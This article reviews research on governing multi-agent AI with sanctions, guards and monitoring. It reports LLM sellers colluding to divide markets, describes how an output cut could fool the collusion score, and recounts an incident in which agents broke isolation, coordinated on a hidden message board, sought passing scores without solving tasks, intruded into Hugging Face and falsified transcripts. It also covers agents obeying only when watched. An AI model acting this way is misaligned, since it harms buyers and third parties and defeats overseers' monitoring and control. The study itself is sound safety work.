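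In one run, both sellers were under a warning in round 5 that was due to expire in round 11. According to its notice, the second seller had completed one clean round and needed one more for relief. A seller earns a credit after two clean rounds and can spend it to lower the fine by one level, but gets no relief while the market remains too concentrated. The limit is 0.65 for the sum of the squared market shares, which two sellers reach when one has about 77% of a product's sales.

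Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues give a condition for deterrence, pS ≥ Δπ, where p is the chance that collusion leads to a penalty, S is the expected penalty and Δπ is the gain from colluding. In their example, a 35% fine costs a colluding seller $630, so it deters collusion if the chance of being fined is at least 56%. The required chance falls to 26% for a 75% fine and 20% for a 100% fine.

### What enforcement did to collusion

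The experiment used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each paired with a copy of itself and with each of the others. The sellers had no rules in one condition. In another, their prompts included a ban on collusion, market division and restricting output. In the third, they were subject to the governance graph. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues ran each condition 90 times and scored collusion from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe) by how far concentration and specialisation exceeded the competitive level.

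| | No rules | Written rules only | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44% | 6% |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71% | 69% | 24% |

Enforcement lowered the average score for all six pairings. The written ban had no reliable effect. It helped with Grok-4 Fast, but pairs of GPT-5 Mini colluded more with the ban than without it (3.60 compared with 2.93).

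The threat of sanctions alone was not enough to keep the sellers from breaking the rules. The engine took action in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. These sellers mostly broke the rules first and adjusted afterwards, whereas the firms in the warehouse with punishing robots were supposed to foresee the punishment and never cheat.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the fines. Every round, the sellers in the third condition received a notice in their prompts with their current standing and advice to diversify across products. The written ban never changed and included no such feedback. A fourth condition, with the same notices but no fines, would have separated the effect of the fines from that of the advice. A notice inside the agent's prompt is also closer to direct correction than a fine.

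A more serious problem is that the score uses two of the measures that trigger the penalties, so sellers can improve on those measures and still overcharge. In the example, suppose both sellers cut production of both products by 18%, to about 38 and 22 units. The price rises from $63 to $70, and each seller earns about $1,580, $137 more than under competition. Market shares and specialisation don't change, so the collusion score is zero. The Oracle might notice the simultaneous cut, but a gradual one would be harder to catch. The 16% fall in sellers' profits under enforcement doesn't show how much buyers gained, because it may partly reflect the fines.

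### When a written rule works

Written rules can work much better than they did in this market. *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested four models on a task in which an agent could give a restricted file to a specialist in its own organisation or to a more valuable one outside. Sending the file outside required approval or authorised removal of the sensitive content.

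| Rule or safeguard | Violations in 384 runs | Tasks completed without a violation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46 | 86% |
| Short written rule | 27 | 91% |
| Detailed written rule | 0 | 95% |
| Guard that checks the file's current label | 22 | 93% |
| Guard that checks the file's original restrictions | 0 | 96% |

The detailed rule explained that summarising, translating or relabelling a file doesn't lift its restrictions. No agent given this rule attempted a violation. With the better guard, agents attempted violations in 51 runs. The guard blocked every attempt, and in 44 of those runs the agent then finished the task properly.

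The incentives probably explain much of the difference from the market experiment. An agent with an approved file earned 9 points, compared with 10 for breaking the rule, whereas dividing the market in the example raises a seller's profit by a quarter. The file rule also covered a specific action, while market division develops over many rounds and no single quantity has to look wrong. Zero violations in 384 runs is still consistent with a true rate of up to about 1%.

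### Changing one rule and nothing else

These comparisons change several things at once. Chen (2026), in *Institutional Red-Teaming*, isolates the effect of a single rule by keeping the models, goals and task the same. Three agents have 12 units of resources between them and must contribute enough to reach a shared target within three rounds. If they fall short, a rule determines who is eliminated. Elimination stands for consequences such as shutting an agent down or cutting its budget. Chen compared five rules in 33,924 games, using seven models and 228 combinations of resources and targets. The table gives the average share of agents eliminated for three of the models.

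| Who loses if contributions fall short | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.1 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody until the end, then everyone | 41% | 23% | 0% |
| One agent at random | 16% | 40% | 21% |
| One agent, by vote | 18% | 76% | 47% |
| The poorest agent | 48% | 71% | 46% |
| The richest agent | 9% | 37% | 58% |

Changing only the rule moved the elimination rate by 22 to 58 percentage points, depending on the model. But no rule was safest for every model. Eliminating the richest agent worked best with Gemini 3 Pro and worst with Claude Haiku 4.5.

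Eliminating the poorest agent was not clearly the safest rule for any model in any situation. For example, if the agents have 1, 5 and 6 units and the target is 10, the two richer agents can reach it by themselves. If no one contributes in the first round, the poorest agent is eliminated and the other two can still succeed. Some models stated in their reasoning that holding back would get the poorest agent eliminated.

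Chen then deleted the sentence that named the poorest agent as the one to lose, without changing the rule. In single-round games, GPT-5.1 eliminated the poorest agent 81% of the time with the sentence and 22% without it. Chen attributes the difference to the prominence of the name. But without the sentence, agents also couldn't tell who would lose, so the experiment can't separate the effect of prominence from the effect of missing information. Deleting the sentence protected the poorest agent much less in three-round games (87% with it and 65% without), because agents worked out the hidden rule from the first elimination.

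The game is very simple, with three agents that can't communicate, but its results weaken one of the main arguments for governance graphs. Pierucci and colleagues point out that checking 100 agents for harmful interactions means examining 4,950 pairs, while an overseer has to verify a graph only once, however many agents join. But if a rule's effect depends on the model, the overseer has to test the rule again whenever the models change, as Chen recommends.

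### How 1,200 agents defeated their isolation

The July 2026 incident in OpenAI's test environment shows what can happen when a design assumes that agents won't interact. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws and intended each agent to work alone. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) describes how the agents instead found an unauthorised way to communicate, shared discoveries and divided up the work. About 700 of the 1,200 agents took part in an intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

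According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), many of the agents had tasks that no model had ever solved. While looking for ways to get a passing score without solving them, they found messages from other agents. Early in July, staff repaired a service that agents had overloaded. The repair also wiped an earlier message board, which the staff didn't know was significant. Agents had set up another by 8 July.

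*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a group of agents that developed its own rules, assigning tasks and using words such as "HOLD" and "VETO" to avoid interfering with each other. These informal rules could override an agent's own judgement. OpenAI describes one agent that recognised an action as unauthorised and paused, then went ahead when another agent wrote "GO". Other agents refused to take part in the intrusion, but more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board while it was under way soon joined in.

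Wijk and colleagues found agents that risked failing their own tasks to gain information for the group. This casts doubt on the assumption that each agent weighs a penalty against its own gain, although it was not a test of Institutional AI, because the agents faced no governance graph. An agent that values what hundreds of others stand to gain may accept a penalty larger than any benefit to itself. Concern for the group helped these agents cooperate on an attack, though it had helped agents do something useful together in the hidden-effort experiments.

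Törnberg concludes that designers have to study the habits agents develop among themselves as well as the formal rules. Direct measures also matter, because OpenAI later found that its production software and instructions could make models over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in the same kind of test.

### What monitors can't see

Sanctions depend on detecting violations. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) argues that monitoring behaviour fails when a compromised agent stays within its authority and each of its actions looks normal. Agents may also be able to change the evidence. In the file experiment, the weaker guard relied on a label that agents could alter, which caused all 22 of its failures. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts they examined, though only on a small scale.

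Pierucci and colleagues reply that an institution can watch outcomes instead of reading every message. If two sellers divide a market, their sales reveal it even if they coordinate in secret. This is a good answer where the harm is visible, but the output cut shows that it depends on measuring the right outcome. Pierucci and colleagues accept that agents may exploit thresholds and poorly monitored parts of the graph, and they propose deliberately looking for such loopholes and revising the manifest. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* recommends requiring outside confirmation of key facts before high-stakes actions. For example, a pharmacy robot might need a signed prescription. This protects the record from the agent, but a signature proves only who vouched for a fact, so the guarantee fails if the signer is dishonest or somebody steals the signing key.

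### Agents that behave only when watched

An agent might also follow the rules only while it expects a penalty. Proponents of Institutional AI don't regard this as a failure, because they never assumed that agents would accept the rules as their own. They propose monitoring agents throughout deployment, so that those that behave well only when observed will behave well all the time.

That makes coverage very important. OpenAI had monitoring that could have raised the alarm more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but it was not running on these evaluations. Random inspections, like those of the hospital ward, would need less coverage.

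Some agents don't respond even to penalties they can see. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) describes a simulated society in which most sanctioned agents offended again, and one agent received 54 of the 57 sanctions and kept offending. The paper concludes that where sanctions fail, technical controls must block the actions themselves. This is strong evidence against relying on fines alone, although Institutional AI also includes suspension, which works even on an agent that ignores penalties, as long as it can't get back in.

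Agents may also avoid the institution. *PAVE* (2026) summarises an experiment in which agents could choose between a group that punished free-riders and one that didn't. Agents based on GPT-4o joined the group with punishment and cooperated, while models trained to reason chose the other group and exploited it. To sanction such agents, a marketplace has to make its rules a condition of entry. It also has to stop a suspended agent from returning as a fresh copy, which is why Törnberg wants an identifiable person or organisation that operates the agent to be responsible for it.

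### Who enforces the rules?

If an AI system decides who has broken a rule, other agents may deceive it or collude with it. The market experiment avoids this by detecting violations with fixed calculations and using a Controller that can make only the moves in the manifest. Every penalty goes into an append-only log, so auditors can check each one against the published rules.

Fixed calculations work for market shares, but people or a language model must judge whether a scientific review is superficial or a message is an improper instruction. Törnberg would let AI evaluators keep their authority only while they perform well, require them to record their reasons, and allow appeals to independent reviewers. Reviewers should come from different operators and, where possible, different model families, since copies of one model may make the same errors.

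Törnberg admits that performance targets can encourage conformity and that appeals can repeat the original bias, and proposes testing such arrangements on matched groups of agents that differ only in their rules, as Chen did with a much simpler game. Nobody has run these tests yet, so the evidence is still considerably better for enforcement by fixed programs than for enforcement by AI systems.

### What rules and sanctions guarantee

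| | Sanctions under a governance graph | Guards that block actions | Written rules alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which agents? | Agents that respond to penalties and can't escape them by leaving or returning under a new identity | Any agent whose actions must all pass through the guard | Agents that tend to follow the instruction |
| What does it ensure? | Breaking the rule doesn't pay if the expected penalty is at least as large as the gain; in the experiment, measured collusion fell but didn't stop | The forbidden action doesn't take effect, though agents may still attempt it | Nothing in any single case; results ranged from no violations to no reliable improvement |
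| For how long? | While monitoring continues and the penalties still outweigh the gains; a new model calls for a new test | While no agent finds a way round the guard | Until the model, its instructions or its incentives change |
| On what assumptions? | The overseer measures the right outcome, knows what agents gain and can collect the penalty; the enforcer is sound | The overseer knows what to forbid, and agents can't alter the records that the guard trusts | The rule covers the case, and agents have little to gain by breaking it |
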